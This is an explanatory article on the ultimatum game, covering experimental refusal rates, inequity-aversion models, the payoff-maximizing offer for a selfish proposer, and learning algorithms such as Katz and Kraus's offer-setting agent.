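# Self-interested agents that set offers by predicting when people will refuse

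## The ultimatum game and why people refuse low offers

The ultimatum game is a bargaining experiment for two people. One of them, the proposer, suggests how to divide a sum of money, and the other, the responder, accepts or refuses. If the responder accepts, they divide the money as proposed, and if not, both get nothing. They play only one round and cannot haggle. Economists and psychologists have published thousands of experiments with the game and its variants, largely because responders repeatedly turn down money, which simple economic theory rules out.

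The game is also the simplest case of a problem faced by anyone who makes take-it-or-leave-it offers for gain, such as an employer naming a wage, a seller naming a price, or a computer program doing either job. A proposer that cares only about its own payoff still needs to predict what the responder will refuse, because a refusal leaves it with nothing. A good prediction may lead it to make an offer that looks generous. Whether such prediction is an adequate substitute for caring about the responder depends a good deal on why people refuse.

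### The rules and the standard prediction

The offer, x, is the fraction of the sum that goes to the responder, and the proposer keeps 1 − x. If the sum is $10, an offer of 0.3 means $3 for the responder and $7 for the proposer. Both players know the size of the sum and the rules.

The standard prediction assumes that both players want as much money as possible and nothing else, and that each knows this about the other. The reasoning starts at the end of the game. A responder who faces any positive offer is choosing between that amount and nothing, and so takes the money. The proposer can work this out beforehand, and therefore offers the smallest amount the rules allow, say one cent out of $10. Game theorists call this way of reasoning backward induction. (An offer of exactly zero leaves the responder indifferent, which is why the prediction usually mentions the smallest positive amount.)

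Suppose that a responder plans to refuse anything below 40%, and that the proposer offers exactly 40%. Neither can gain by changing plans alone, because a lower offer would be refused and the responder would win nothing by becoming more lenient. The pair of plans is therefore a Nash equilibrium, and, as Güth and Kocher (2013) point out in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments*, the same construction works for every possible division of the money. Reasoning backward from the responder's decision rules out the equilibria that depend on a threat the responder would not carry out. Once the proposer has offered 10%, refusing would cost the responder that 10%, so a responder who wants only money would accept. The proposer can therefore ignore the threat to refuse.

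Real responders do refuse low offers, though, so a proposer as selfish as the theory assumes can still do badly by offering a cent.

### What people offer and what they refuse

The first ultimatum game experiment came about partly by chance. In September 1977, Werner Güth was in his first month as a professor of economics in Cologne when a workshop for game theorists and social psychologists offered money for experiments, and he received 1,000 German marks. Bargaining studies at the time usually let participants talk face to face, so physical attraction, old acquaintance and impressions of trustworthiness could influence the bargaining. Güth later recalled, in a paper with Kocher, that he wanted to exclude such influences and see whether fair outcomes would survive in the simplest strategic setting he could think of.

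In *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining* (Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze, 1982), proposers divided sums of 4 to 10 marks and offered 36.7% on average, far more than the smallest coin. One responder refused 1.20 marks out of 4 (30%). These figures are reported in *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003), which pooled 75 results from 37 papers and 25 countries. Across these results, the average offer was 40.4%, and responders refused 16.2% of offers. Tisserand's *Ultimatum game* later pooled 97 observations from 42 articles and found an average offer of 42.3%.

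The average refusal rate reflects only the offers that proposers actually made, and most proposers avoid very low offers. An average of 16% is therefore compatible with responders refusing low offers nearly every time. Güth and Kocher report that the equal split is the most common offer and that responders almost always accept offers of 40 to 50%. Acceptance drops as offers shrink, and it quickly approaches zero below 20%. *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (2017) gives the rule of thumb that about half of responders refuse offers below 30%.

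Results vary considerably around these figures. In the studies Oosterbeek and colleagues discuss, the average offer ranges from 26% in a group of 21 people in Peru to 51% in a group of 11 in Japan, though samples that small should not carry much weight. When they grouped the results by world region, they found no significant differences in offers, but responders in Asia refused a given offer more often than responders in the United States. Refusal rates are more extreme in some small societies. *Statistical physics of human cooperation* reports that the Gusii almost universally reject very unfair offers, while the Shuar almost always accept them.

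People may refuse low offers partly because the amounts are trivial, since refusals become rarer as the sum being divided grows. But this effect is small. In the pooled data, raising the whole sum by 48% reduced refusals by about as much as raising the responder's share by one percentage point. The average sum in these studies was about $37, so for a responder who gets 40% of it, the first change is worth around $7 and the second 37 cents. Responders evidently consider how much money they would get, but give much more weight to how it compares with the proposer's amount.

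### The rejection threshold and how to measure it

A responder's rejection threshold, also called the minimum acceptable offer, is the smallest share he or she will accept in a given situation. Someone with a threshold of 0.25 accepts $2.50 out of $10 and refuses $2.40. Thresholds differ from person to person, so a proposer who meets a stranger can at best know how likely the stranger is to accept each possible offer (the acceptance curve).

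The definition assumes that a person who accepts some share would also accept any larger one, which is mostly true. Güth and Kocher note that a small but persistent number of people refuse offers of more than half, though such offers are rare. *Why People Reject Advantageous Offers* (2004) examines this pattern in a video experiment run in China. A single minimum is misleading for these responders because they also have a maximum.

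Experimenters can measure a responder's threshold in two ways. The more common one is to record how people answer actual offers, but each answer gives only a bound. A responder who accepts 40% has a threshold of 40% or less, and might have accepted 10%. Because most offers are fairly high, most answers give little information about the threshold, and there is little data on the low offers that a proposer looking for a bargain would most want to know about.

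The other way, which economists call the strategy method, is to ask responders what they would accept before they see the offer, and then apply their answer to the offer they receive. Some experimenters ask for a yes or no to every possible offer. Others ask only for a cutoff, which gives a threshold for every participant but cannot record that someone would refuse a high offer such as 80%. All the strategy-method studies in Oosterbeek and colleagues' collection used the cutoff.

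With the size of the offer held constant, the refusal rate in the pooled data was about 13 percentage points higher when responders had to commit in advance than when they responded to an actual offer. Güth and his colleague Reinhard Tietz had earlier suggested that asking in advance makes fairness matter more to responders, and Oosterbeek and colleagues take the gap as confirmation. It is plausible that people are stricter when they state what would be acceptable in principle than when they have to turn down $2 they have just been offered.

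The 13-point estimate is uncertain, however, because it seems to rest on only about three results. Twelve of the 75 results came from the strategy method, but nine results had no refusal rate because studies of that kind tend to report average minimums instead. The remaining three or so came from different experiments with different participants, so something other than the method may account for part of the gap. Still, if the direction of the gap is right, a proposer that took stated minimums at face value would tend to offer more than it had to.

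### A responder who dislikes being behind

The best-known formal account of refusal comes from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, who published it in 1999 under the name of inequity aversion. In their model people care about their own money and also dislike unequal outcomes. The dislike has two parts. One, with weight α (alpha), applies when a person has less than the other. The other, with weight β (beta), applies when a person has more. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2025) build on this formula in *Social preferences or moral concerns*, and without the moral term that they add to it, a player's utility is:

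own payoff − α × (amount by which one is behind) − β × (amount by which one is ahead)

Only one of the last two terms can apply at a time. A responder who accepts an offer x below one half ends up with x while the proposer has 1 − x. The responder is behind by (1 − x) − x, or 1 − 2x, so accepting is worth

U = x − α(1 − 2x).

Refusing leaves both players with zero. Nobody is ahead or behind, and the utility is 0. The responder therefore accepts when x − α(1 − 2x) is at least 0. Collecting the terms in x gives x(1 + 2α) ≥ α, and so the rejection threshold is

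x = α / (1 + 2α).

The threshold is 0.5/2, or 0.25, when α = 0.5, and one third when α = 1. A responder with α = 0 is the money-maximizer of the standard prediction and accepts any offer. Suppose the sum is $10 and the responder has α = 0.5. An offer of $2 leaves a gap of $6, which lowers the responder's utility by 3, so accepting gives 2 − 3 = −1. Refusing gives 0, so the responder refuses. An offer of $3 leaves a gap of $4, which lowers utility by 2, so accepting gives 3 − 2 = +1 and the responder accepts.

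The threshold stays below one half for any α (α = 4 gives 0.44), which fits the fact that people almost always accept equal splits. Solving the formula for α gives α = t/(1 − 2t), where t is the threshold. If about half of responders refuse offers below 30%, this loosely suggests that the median responder has an α of about 0.75. The weight β does not affect the threshold, because a responder with a low offer is never ahead, but it does affect how much a proposer would choose to give.

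The model is useful for prediction because it describes a responder with a single number, but it gets some things wrong. The size of the sum drops out of the formula, so a responder who refuses 20% of $10 should also refuse 20% of $10,000, whereas actual refusals become somewhat rarer as sums grow. The model also can't account for people who refuse more than half unless β is greater than 1, which would describe someone willing to throw away a dollar of their own to be a dollar less ahead. And α measures only how strongly a person reacts to being behind, not whether that reaction should be called a sense of fairness. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe call it spite, because in their setting an aversion to being behind is mathematically the same as attaching a negative value to the other person's money.

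### Other explanations of refusal

A rival view holds that responders refuse low offers to punish the proposer for choosing to treat them badly. If so, they should refuse the same division less often when nobody chose it. The Fehr–Schmidt model predicts no such difference, because it assumes that responders care only about the final amounts.

Others attribute refusal to moral principle. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe examine one version of this idea, in which people ask themselves what would happen if everyone acted as they do. On its own, this reasoning does not lead to refusals. People whose threshold is higher than their own offer would get nothing when paired with a copy of themselves, which gives them a reason not to hold out for more than they would give. In the model, people refuse positive offers if and only if they have some spite, and moral concern then raises the thresholds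 of those whose spite is small. As the authors acknowledge, this result is proved for one definition of morality, and a rule such as "never go along with unfair treatment" would produce refusals directly. Their estimates from earlier experimental data are perhaps more informative. Two types of people set positive thresholds. One type gives away nothing when the other side cannot refuse, while the other gives away a substantial share, so a refusal is poor evidence that the person refusing is fair-minded.

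One explanation is that responders learn slowly. Refusing a small offer costs them little, so they may need many rounds to see that refusing earns them nothing. Güth and Kocher doubt that mistakes of any kind can explain the pattern. Mistakes should be more common when less money is at stake, which would account for some extra refusals of the lowest offers, but responders also refuse substantial sums at very high rates.

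Cooper and Dutcher's *The dynamics of responder behavior in ultimatum games* (2011) used data from seven papers in which people played repeatedly against changing strangers. Experienced responders were more likely to accept high offers and more likely to refuse low ones. The second result contradicts the slow-learning explanation, which predicts that people will accept low offers more often with practice. Of the theories compared, those based on reciprocity (treating others as they treated you) fitted best. A person was also less likely to accept a given offer when the previous offer, from somebody else, had been larger, a pattern that a fixed α cannot produce.

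## The best offer for a proposer who cares only about its own payoff

People refuse offers for several reasons, but a proposer that only wants money doesn't need to know which one applies. It can calculate its best offer from the acceptance curve, F(x), alone.

### The expected payoff

Since the responder accepts an offer of x with probability F(x), the offer earns the proposer, on average,

(1 − x) × F(x).

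If 60% of responders accept an offer of 0.3, for example, the proposer earns 0.7 × 0.6, or 0.42, on average. It earns 0.5 from an equal split that everybody accepts, so the equal split is the better offer here.

Offer-shading means lowering an offer toward the predicted rejection threshold to keep more. The natural starting point is an offer the responder is certain to accept, usually the equal split. A proposer that offers 0.3 instead of 0.5 has shaded its offer by 0.2, which it keeps only if the responder still accepts. A proposer that knows the exact threshold can shade down to it without risk, but one that knows only how likely the responder is to refuse each offer has to decide where to stop, because each step down may add some risk of refusal.

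Suppose it considers raising the offer by a tiny amount, d. This costs it d whenever the responder would have accepted anyway, which happens with probability F(x), so the average cost is d × F(x). In return, the chance of acceptance goes up by d × f(x), where f is the slope of F, and each additional acceptance brings in 1 − x. The best offer is the one at which the cost and the gain are equal:

(1 − x) f(x) = F(x), or 1 − x = F(x)/f(x).

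Raising the offer slightly means the proposer keeps less from every deal it would have made anyway, but it also makes acceptance more likely. The proposer should keep raising the offer until the expected gain from extra acceptances no longer exceeds the amount it gives up on those deals. If the acceptance curve is steep, a small concession wins over many responders and is probably worth making. The concession is also worth more to a proposer keeping 90% than to one keeping 55%, because the first has more to lose from a refusal.

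(The condition finds the best offer when the curve is smooth and the expected payoff has a single peak. If the curve has jumps or several steep stretches, the proposer has to compare the candidates directly.)

Suppose responders' thresholds are uniformly distributed from 0 to 0.5, so each threshold in that range is equally common. Then F(x) = 2x up to an offer of 0.5, and everyone accepts anything higher. The slope is 2, so F(x)/f(x) = x, and the condition becomes 1 − x = x, which makes the best offer 0.5. That offer earns an average of 0.5, while an offer of 0.25 would earn 0.75 × 0.5, or 0.375, and an offer of 0.4 would earn 0.48. A proposer who doesn't care about the responder's welfare therefore splits the money equally with everyone, including people who would have accepted almost nothing.

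### Knowing the population and knowing the person

A proposer that can read each responder's threshold instead offers exactly that amount, so a person with a threshold of 0.1 gets 0.1 and a person with a threshold of 0.4 gets 0.4. Everyone still accepts, but responders now get only 0.25 on average, while the proposer keeps 0.75. The total is the same in both cases, so the proposer gains exactly what the responders lose. Responders with the lowest thresholds lose the most, and those who insist on half lose nothing.

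The loss looks even worse in the Fehr–Schmidt model, where a responder offered exactly their threshold is indifferent between accepting and refusing. A proposer who predicts perfectly therefore leaves every responder with some money but, by their own reckoning, no better off than if they had refused.

In this example, responders are protected because a proposer who cannot tell lenient people from strict ones has to treat them all as though they might be strict. Even crude prediction removes much of that protection. Suppose the proposer can tell only whether a person's threshold is below or above 0.25. Its best offer is then 0.25 to the lenient half, all of whom accept, and still 0.5 to the strict half. The average offer falls from 0.5 to 0.375, which is half the drop that perfect prediction would cause. With four equal groups instead of two, the average falls to about 0.31.

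The protection also depends on having enough strict people. Suppose that some responders accept 10% and the rest insist on half. Offering everyone half earns the proposer 0.5 per responder, while offering everyone 10% earns an average of 0.9 times the lenient fraction. If fewer than four ninths of responders (about 44%) are strict, the proposer earns more by offering everyone 10% and getting nothing from those who refuse. A proposer who could identify the strict responders would offer them half, so in this case better prediction gets strict responders more money and makes no difference to lenient ones.

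A proposer who knows which community a responder belongs to would gain little from also knowing their demographic profile. *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies* (Henrich, McElreath and colleagues, 2006) reports ultimatum games in 15 populations, from Tanzanian foragers to American students, that used the strategy method to measure responders' thresholds. In an analysis of 302 people, population accounted for 34.4% of the variation in thresholds. Adding sex, age, education, household size, income and wealth raised this by only about seven points, to 41.5%. A person's previous answers to offers may reveal much more than age or income does, so these results don't show that thresholds are inherently unpredictable.

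### Best offers to Kenyan farmers and American students

*Fair farmers, self-interested students?*, part of CORE Econ's introductory economics textbook, compares farmers in Kenya with students in the United States, using some of that project's data. Proposers could offer 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50% of the sum. The acceptance rates below come from the textbook's table of refusals, and each expected payoff is the share the proposer keeps multiplied by the acceptance rate.

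| Offer | Farmers who accept | Expected payoff with farmers | Students who accept | Expected payoff with students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 0% | 0% | 60% | 54% |
| 20% | 10% | 8% | 65% | 52% |
| 30% | 52% | 36.4% | 85% | 59.5% |
| 40% | 96% | 57.6% | 90% | 54% |
| 50% | 100% | 50% | 100% | 50% |

The best offer is 40% to the farmers and 30% to the students. (At one point CORE Econ puts the farmers' acceptance of 40% at 89% instead of 96%. That would lower the expected payoff to about 53%, and 40% would still be the best offer.)

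The farmers' column shows how the formula's condition applies to large steps. When the proposer raises its offer from 30% to 40%, it gives up 10 points on the 52% of deals it would have made anyway, an average loss of 5.2 points. But another 44% of farmers now accept, and the proposer earns 60 points from each of those deals, an average gain of 26.4. Going from 40% to 50% loses 9.6 points and gains only 2, so a selfish proposer stops at 40%.

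With the students, the proposer's payoff varies much less between offers. Offers of 10% and 40% both earn the proposer an average of 54%, after allowing for refusals, so a proposer that looks only at its own payoff has no reason to prefer one over the other. But the responder gets an average of 6% from the first and 36% from the second. The threat of refusal gives the students little protection because so many of them accept 10%.

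The estimate for the students is also uncertain. *Homo Æqualis* (Barr, Wallace and colleagues, 2009) lists only 19 student responders in the project's ultimatum game, so one person changes an acceptance rate by about five percentage points. If two more students had refused an offer of 30%, it would no longer have been the best offer.

About half of the farmers offered 40%. CORE Econ concludes that the farmers' offers are consistent with self-interest, but notes that an aversion to inequality could have produced the same offers. The farmers appear to be two peoples combined, the Gusii and the Maragoli, since the table implies an average minimum acceptable offer of 34%, midway between their averages of 38% and 30%. According to Barr and colleagues, Gusii proposers offered 40% on average, close to the best selfish offer. Maragoli proposers offered only 25% on average, less than their average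 responder would accept, and many of them would have made more money by offering more.

In the textbook's chart, the students' most common offer is 30%, which again matches the calculation, and only 11% of proposers offered 40% or more. But Barr and colleagues report that the project's students offered 41% on average, and the chart and this average can't both be right if they describe the same people. The evidence that behaviour matches the theory is therefore much stronger for the Gusii than for the students.

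### How risk aversion raises the offer

A sure $5 and a 50% chance of $10 have the same expected payoff, but most people would rather have the sure $5. A proposer with this preference will offer more to reduce the chance of a refusal.

*“Economic man” in cross-cultural perspective* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2005) gives an example in which everyone accepts an offer of 40% and two thirds of people accept 10%. Offering 40% leaves the proposer with 60% for certain. Offering 10% leaves 90% two thirds of the time, which also averages 60%. A proposer who cares only about the average is indifferent, while one who dislikes risk offers 40%.

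Economists often model risk aversion by replacing the amount of money kept, 1 − x, with (1 − x)^r, where r is a number between 0 and 1. When r = 1 the proposer is neutral toward risk, and smaller values mean more aversion. If r = 0.81, an even chance of $10 is worth about $4.25 for sure, and if r = 0.5 it is worth $2.50. The proposer now maximizes (1 − x)^r × F(x), and the condition for the best offer becomes

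1 − x = r × F(x)/f(x).

A smaller r reduces the right-hand side, so the proposer keeps less and offers more. Reducing r has no effect in the example with uniform thresholds, where the best offer is already 0.5 and nobody would refuse it.

Risk aversion has a modest effect on the textbook's figures. The value 0.81 comes from laboratory experiments by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, and it leaves the best offers at 40% for the farmers and 30% for the students. The best offer jumps to 50% only when r falls below about 0.48 for the students and about 0.22 for the farmers. Someone with an r of 0.22 would accept 43 cents in place of a 50% chance of $10. Ordinary risk aversion may change which offer is best when two earn nearly the same, but it does not make a selfish proposer generous to people who rarely refuse.

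### What proposers offered in small-scale societies

Before the study with the Kenyan farmers, the same project ran a first round of experiments in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers, with 564 pairs playing for at least a day's wages. The researchers asked whether a purely selfish proposer who knew how people in the community responded would have made the observed offers.

The problem was that responders had answered only the offers they received. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2004), in *Estimating risk aversion from Ultimatum Game data*, dealt with this by fitting a smooth S-shaped curve, the logistic function, to the answers from each society. In terms of acceptance, the curve is

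F(x) = e^(a + bx) / (1 + e^(a + bx)),

where b sets how steeply acceptance rises and a moves the curve to the left or right. With a = −5.6 and b = 20, for instance, half of responders accept 28%. The best offer for a selfish, risk-neutral proposer is then about 40%, which 8% of responders still refuse. A proposer facing such a curve shouldn't try to eliminate refusals, because winning over the last few strict people would mean giving more to everyone else.

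With samples this small, one or two refusals could change the curve a good deal. The researchers therefore drew 10,000 random samples, with replacement, from each society's data and fitted a curve to each sample. Each curve represented the belief of one imaginary proposer, who might have seen a slightly different set of bargains. They then calculated the best offer for each curve and each level of risk aversion, with r ranging from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, and looked for the r that brought the calculated offers closest to the real ones.

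Henrich and colleagues report that average offers were higher than the estimated payoff-maximizing offer in the societies where they could calculate it. For the Achuar, Shona, Orma and Sangu herders, this held in all 1,000 resamples. It failed to hold in about a quarter of resamples for the Hadza and in more than half for the Sangu farmers, so these two groups may well have offered about what a selfish, risk-neutral proposer would.

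Risk aversion did not explain the excess in the other groups. Among the groups whose offers required risk aversion to explain, the Shona required the least, and even their offers implied that someone would accept a sure 4 cents in place of an even chance of $9 (r is about 0.13). Nobody that averse to risk could farm or trade. The researchers also measured risk preferences directly among the Mapuche and the Sangu with a series of gambles. People's choices in these gambles did not predict their offers, and on average both groups liked risk. The estimates of r are imprecise where refusals were rare, and Henrich and colleagues acknowledge that a value of 0.81 fits some of the data sets almost as well as the best value. But the direct measurements do not depend on the refusal data, and they also suggest that risk aversion does not explain the offers.

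The researchers thought pessimism was more plausible, because proposers did not know the true refusal rates and someone unsure of the odds may act as if they are bad. To test this, they took the highest of the 1,000 resampled estimates of the best offer for each group, which corresponds to the most pessimistic belief. Among the Mapuche this was 33%, and the average offer was 33.5%. The figures were 25% and 26% for the Machiguenga, 40% and 43% for the Orma, and 40% and 44% for the Shona. Henrich and colleagues suggest that proposers guess the highest offer that anyone might refuse and offer just above it.

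This fits those four groups fairly well, but it requires the average proposer to hold about the most pessimistic belief in a thousand. It also doesn't fit the Achuar, who offered 12 points more than the most pessimistic estimate, or the Sangu herders, who offered 8 points more. The researchers mention other possible motives, including a fear that a refusal would be an awkward insult. A proposer might also want to be fair. Barr and colleagues show that proposers who dislike inequality as much as responders do will offer more than the minimum the responder would accept, if the dislike is strong enough.

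The calculation had to exclude six societies. Responders in four of them, including the Aché of Paraguay, refused no offers. Nearly all Aché offers were close to half, so we can't tell whether Aché responders would have refused lower ones. The other two were the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, who were about as likely to refuse high offers as low ones.

The second round of experiments avoided much of this difficulty by using the strategy method. The payoff-maximizing offer was 10% in eight populations and 50% in two, according to Henrich and colleagues. The best selfish offer therefore depends enormously on who the responders are. (People seem to be stricter when they answer in advance, so the best offers in face-to-face bargaining could be lower still.)

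In five of the populations, fewer than 15% of responders would refuse an offer of 10%. A selfish proposer who offered 10% would earn at least 76% of the sum on average, compared with at most 60% from offering 40%. Yet average offers in these populations ranged from 27% among the Tsimane of Bolivia to 40% on Yasawa Island in Fiji. If these proposers were trying to maximize their own income, they greatly overestimated how often responders would refuse low offers.

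Some evidence suggests that proposers think about refusal. Henrich, McElreath and colleagues (2006), in *Supporting Online Material for Costly Punishment Across Human Societies*, compared average offers with responders' thresholds across 14 populations. Average offers correlated only weakly with the average threshold (0.14), but more strongly with the offer that would satisfy 80% of responders (0.42). A proposer worried about refusal would pay more attention to strict responders than to the average one. But with only 14 populations, both correlations are very uncertain.

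### Auctions and posted prices

The formula (1 − x)F(x) also appears in auction theory. In a first-price auction, everyone submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays their bid. A bidder who bids the item's full value to them gains nothing by winning, so bidders bid less, which economists call bid-shading. If the item is worth v to a bidder and a bid of b wins with probability G(b), the expected gain is (v − b)G(b), which is the proposer's formula with v in place of 1. Suppose two bidders' values are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. If one always bids half their value, a bid of b from the other wins with probability 2b, and their best bid is v/2, so it is an equilibrium for both to bid half their value.

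The bidder's and proposer's problems are alike only in their algebra. A bidder who shades its bid too much loses to a higher bid, and the seller still gets paid. The bidder therefore needs to predict its rivals but doesn't need to know what the seller would consider fair. If a proposer offers too little, the recipient refuses and neither of them gets any money.

More responders push offers down, whereas more bidders in an auction push bids up. If thresholds are uniform from 0 to 0.5 and the proposer makes the same offer x to two people, either of whom can accept, the chance that at least one accepts is 1 − (1 − 2x)², and the best offer falls from 0.5 to one third. In an experiment reported by CORE Econ, the average accepted offer fell from 43% with one responder to 26% with two, partly because individuals refused less often when they had a competitor. Refusing was less useful as a punishment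 because it no longer ensured that the proposer got nothing.

Posting a price is closer to making an ultimatum offer. Suppose an item costs the seller nothing to supply, and the seller does not know what it is worth to the buyer. The seller then earns, on average, the price multiplied by the chance that the buyer pays it. If the price is 1 − x, these earnings are again (1 − x)F(x). Buyers whose values are spread evenly from 0.5 to 1 correspond to responders whose thresholds are spread evenly from 0.5 down to 0. The best single price is 0.5, while a seller who knew each buyer's value would charge each buyer that value, which averages 0.75. Economists call this perfect price discrimination, and it transfers money from buyers to the seller just as reading thresholds transfers it from responders to the proposer.

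But a buyer and a responder refuse for different reasons. In the standard model, a buyer declines because the item is not worth the price to them, regardless of the seller's profit. A responder who refuses $2 out of $10 would gladly take $2 from almost any other source, but refuses it here because the proposer would keep the other $8. The description of the transaction can also change behaviour even when the payoffs stay the same. Henrich and colleagues report that presenting the ultimatum game as a seller naming a price to a buyer reduces average offers by about 10% of the sum, and that responders appear to accept lower offers as well. An acceptance curve measured in one kind of transaction may therefore be wrong for the other.

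## How agents learn what people will accept

An agent needs an acceptance curve to calculate its best offer. When it meets a new population, it usually doesn't have one and has to estimate it from how people respond to its offers.

### Learning from yes and no

Each yes or no gives the agent only a bound on the responder's threshold. In the usual version of the problem, the agent meets each responder once, so it can't narrow that bound with another offer. It can only learn how the population as a whole tends to respond.

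A proposer often learns little from an acceptance. If it offers everyone half and is never refused, it can go on indefinitely without learning whether people would have accepted 40%. To find out, it has to make lower offers and risk refusals, which in the ultimatum game leave both the proposer and the responder with nothing. Computer scientists call this the trade-off between exploration (trying things to learn about them) and exploitation (doing what has worked best so far).

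In *Efficient agents for Cliff-Edge environments with a large set of decision options*, Katz and Kraus compare the proposer to someone who walks toward the edge of a cliff for the view. The proposer's payoff rises as the offer gets closer to the point where it would be refused, and drops to zero if the offer goes past that point.

Learning the acceptance curve by trying every offer many times and counting the acceptances is very slow. Among the American students in CORE Econ's table, an offer of 30% earned the proposer 59.5% of the sum on average, and an offer of 40% earned 54%. After 25 students have answered the offer of 30%, the estimated acceptance rate still has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. That translates to about 5 points of payoff, nearly as large as the 5.5-point difference the proposer is trying to detect. Testing each of the 101 whole-number offers from 0 to 100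 on 25 people would require more than 2,500 responders, many of whom would receive absurd offers such as 3 or 95.

### From reinforcement to virtual learning

In 1995, the economists Alvin Roth and Ido Erev published an influential learning rule, designed to describe how people learn in games such as this one rather than to earn as much as possible. *Modeling Human Decision Making in Cliff-Edge environments* (Katz and Kraus, 2006) explains that the rule gives every possible offer a weight, and the proposer picks an offer with a probability proportional to its weight. When a responder accepts an offer, its weight grows by roughly the amount the proposer earned. When a responder refuses, the weights stay the same.

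Suppose there are 10 units to divide and each of the 11 possible offers starts with a weight of 10, so each has a 9% chance of being chosen. If the proposer offers 4 and the responder accepts, the proposer earns 6, the weight of that offer rises to about 16, and its chance of being chosen again rises to about 14%. The proposer gradually comes to choose offers that earn a lot, or earn often, more than the others.

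Roth and Erev also passed a small part of each reward to the neighbouring offers, so an accepted offer of 4 slightly strengthens 3 and 5. This reflects the fact that similar offers have similar chances of acceptance, but the rule still learns slowly when there are 100 options instead of 10. It also tends to get stuck, because the proposer rarely tries anything else once a few offers have built up large weights.

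Later researchers changed parts of the rule. Zhong, Wu and Kimbrough (2002) had their agent track the average payoff of each offer, which refusals lowered, and choose the offer with the best average most of the time. Others treated the offers as a row of slot machines with unknown odds. The Gittins index is an optimal strategy for that problem, but it assumes that playing one machine reveals nothing about the others. That assumption fails for offers, because the response to an offer of 40 reveals something about how an offer of 41 would be received.

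Virtual learning uses that information. If a responder accepts 40, the agent also counts every higher offer as a success, because someone who takes 40 would presumably take more. If a responder refuses 40, it also counts every lower offer as a failure. One answer can update the agent's record for dozens of offers, and the agent soon stops considering the hopeless ones. Katz and Kraus remark that without virtual learning it is easy to find an agent still offering 90% after facing 20 responders.

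The inferences are sound, but the method favours offers that are too high, because all the higher offers also get credit when the best offer succeeds, while the best offer gets none when a higher one succeeds. Katz and Kraus say the economist Nicolaas Vriend pointed out this bias in 1997.

The effect can be large enough to make an agent choose the worse offer. Suppose that 75% of responders accept 30 and 80% accept 40. Offering 30 is better for the proposer, because it earns 52.5 on average, against 48. Now suppose a virtual learner makes each offer 20 times and gets exactly these acceptance rates. Its record for 40 contains 16 acceptances and 4 refusals, plus 15 acceptances carried over from the people who accepted 30. It leaves out the 5 people who refused 30, since they might have accepted 40. That makes 31 acceptances in 35 cases, or 89%. The record for 30 contains 15 acceptances and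 5 refusals, plus 4 refusals carried over from 40, which makes 15 acceptances in 24 cases, or 62.5%. The agent therefore expects to earn about 53 from offering 40 and 44 from offering 30, so it offers 40.

Virtual learning also gives the agent no reason to try a lower offer. If its first offer is 70 and the responder accepts, all offers from 70 to 100 look successful, and 70 is the lowest. An agent that always chooses the offer with the best record keeps offering 70 until a responder refuses. In practice, virtual learners need some random experimentation to move away from their first accepted offer.

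### Katz and Kraus's agent

Katz and Kraus, computer scientists at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, dealt with both problems by making the agent slightly too optimistic. It treats an accepted offer as evidence that somewhat lower offers would have worked as well. The sum is 100, the agent's first offer is random, and it then repeats these steps with each new responder:

1. It makes the offer with the highest score.
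2. If the responder accepts, it records a success for that offer, for every higher offer, and for the 15 offers just below it.
3. If the responder refuses, it records a failure for that offer, for every lower offer, and for the 10 offers just above it.
4. It sets the score of each offer to the average payoff over its recorded cases. A success counts as the amount the agent would have kept, and a failure counts as zero.

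The margins of 15 and 10 apply to the first ten responders. They fall to half that size for the next ten, a third for the ten after that, and so on. The agent therefore makes smaller adjustments as it meets more responders.

In Katz and Kraus's example, the agent offers 70 to its first responder, who accepts. The agent then counts one success for every offer from 55 to 100. Of these, 55 would leave the agent with the most, so it offers 55 to the next person. If that person accepts, the agent offers 40 next, and after another acceptance it offers 25.

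Suppose the fourth responder refuses 25. The agent records a failure for every offer up to 35, so it next tries 36, the lowest offer with no recorded failure. If the fifth responder refuses that too, the agent records failures up to 46 and moves to 47. It lowers its offer by 15 at a time and raises it by 11, with a larger margin after an acceptance than after a refusal. As the records grow longer, each answer matters less and the offer stabilizes.

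The agent counts successes it never observed, since someone who accepted 70 has not shown whether they would accept 55. Katz and Kraus argue that with 100 possible offers, an accepted offer is unlikely to be exactly the lowest the person would take, so a slightly lower one would probably have succeeded too. They consider it more important that these invented successes give the search a direction. The invented successes also counter the upward bias of virtual learning.

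To test the agent, the researchers measured students' acceptance thresholds by having them answer a series of proposals for dividing 100 Israeli shekels. The researchers made up the proposals but told the students they came from other people. They excluded students who answered inconsistently, leaving 28 of the 34 participants' thresholds. They then ran each algorithm against the 28 thresholds, one after another. Because the order affects what an algorithm learns early on, they used 200 random orders and ran every algorithm 50 times on each.

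In another variant, the responder keeps the offered share either way and decides only whether the proposer gets paid, so refusing costs the responder nothing. The table shows the average payoff per responder, in shekels.

| Method | Ultimatum game | Variant with free refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Roth and Erev | 35.55 | 28.93 |
| Zhong, Wu and Kimbrough (modified) | 39.00 | 33.99 |
| Virtual reinforcement learning | 41.30 | 32.41 |
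| Gittins index | 37.43 | 31.88 |
| Gittins index with virtual learning | 37.44 | 30.44 |
| Katz and Kraus's agent | 43.28 | 39.24 |

The new agent earned the most in both games, and its lead was larger when refusing was free. It used the same settings in both games and in two kinds of auction, with no information about which one it was playing. It does not represent the responder or how well the responder does. Its offers stop falling only because refusals lower its own average payoff.

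Katz and Kraus report highly significant differences across the 200 orders, but every order contains the same 28 people. The tests therefore show that the agent's lead doesn't depend on the order in which it meets those people, but they can't show that it would hold for another 28. Dropping the inconsistent responders probably also made the task easier, because all these methods except the simplest assume that people who accept one offer would accept a larger one.

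A proposer that offered everyone half would earn 50 whenever the responder accepted. Unless at least four of the 28 students refused equal splits, it would have earned more than the best algorithm's average of 43.28 without learning anything. The comparison is a little unfair, because the learning agent starts with a random offer and no knowledge of people, and its early mistakes lower its average. But a designer who knows that nearly everyone accepts half could have the agent start with that offer.

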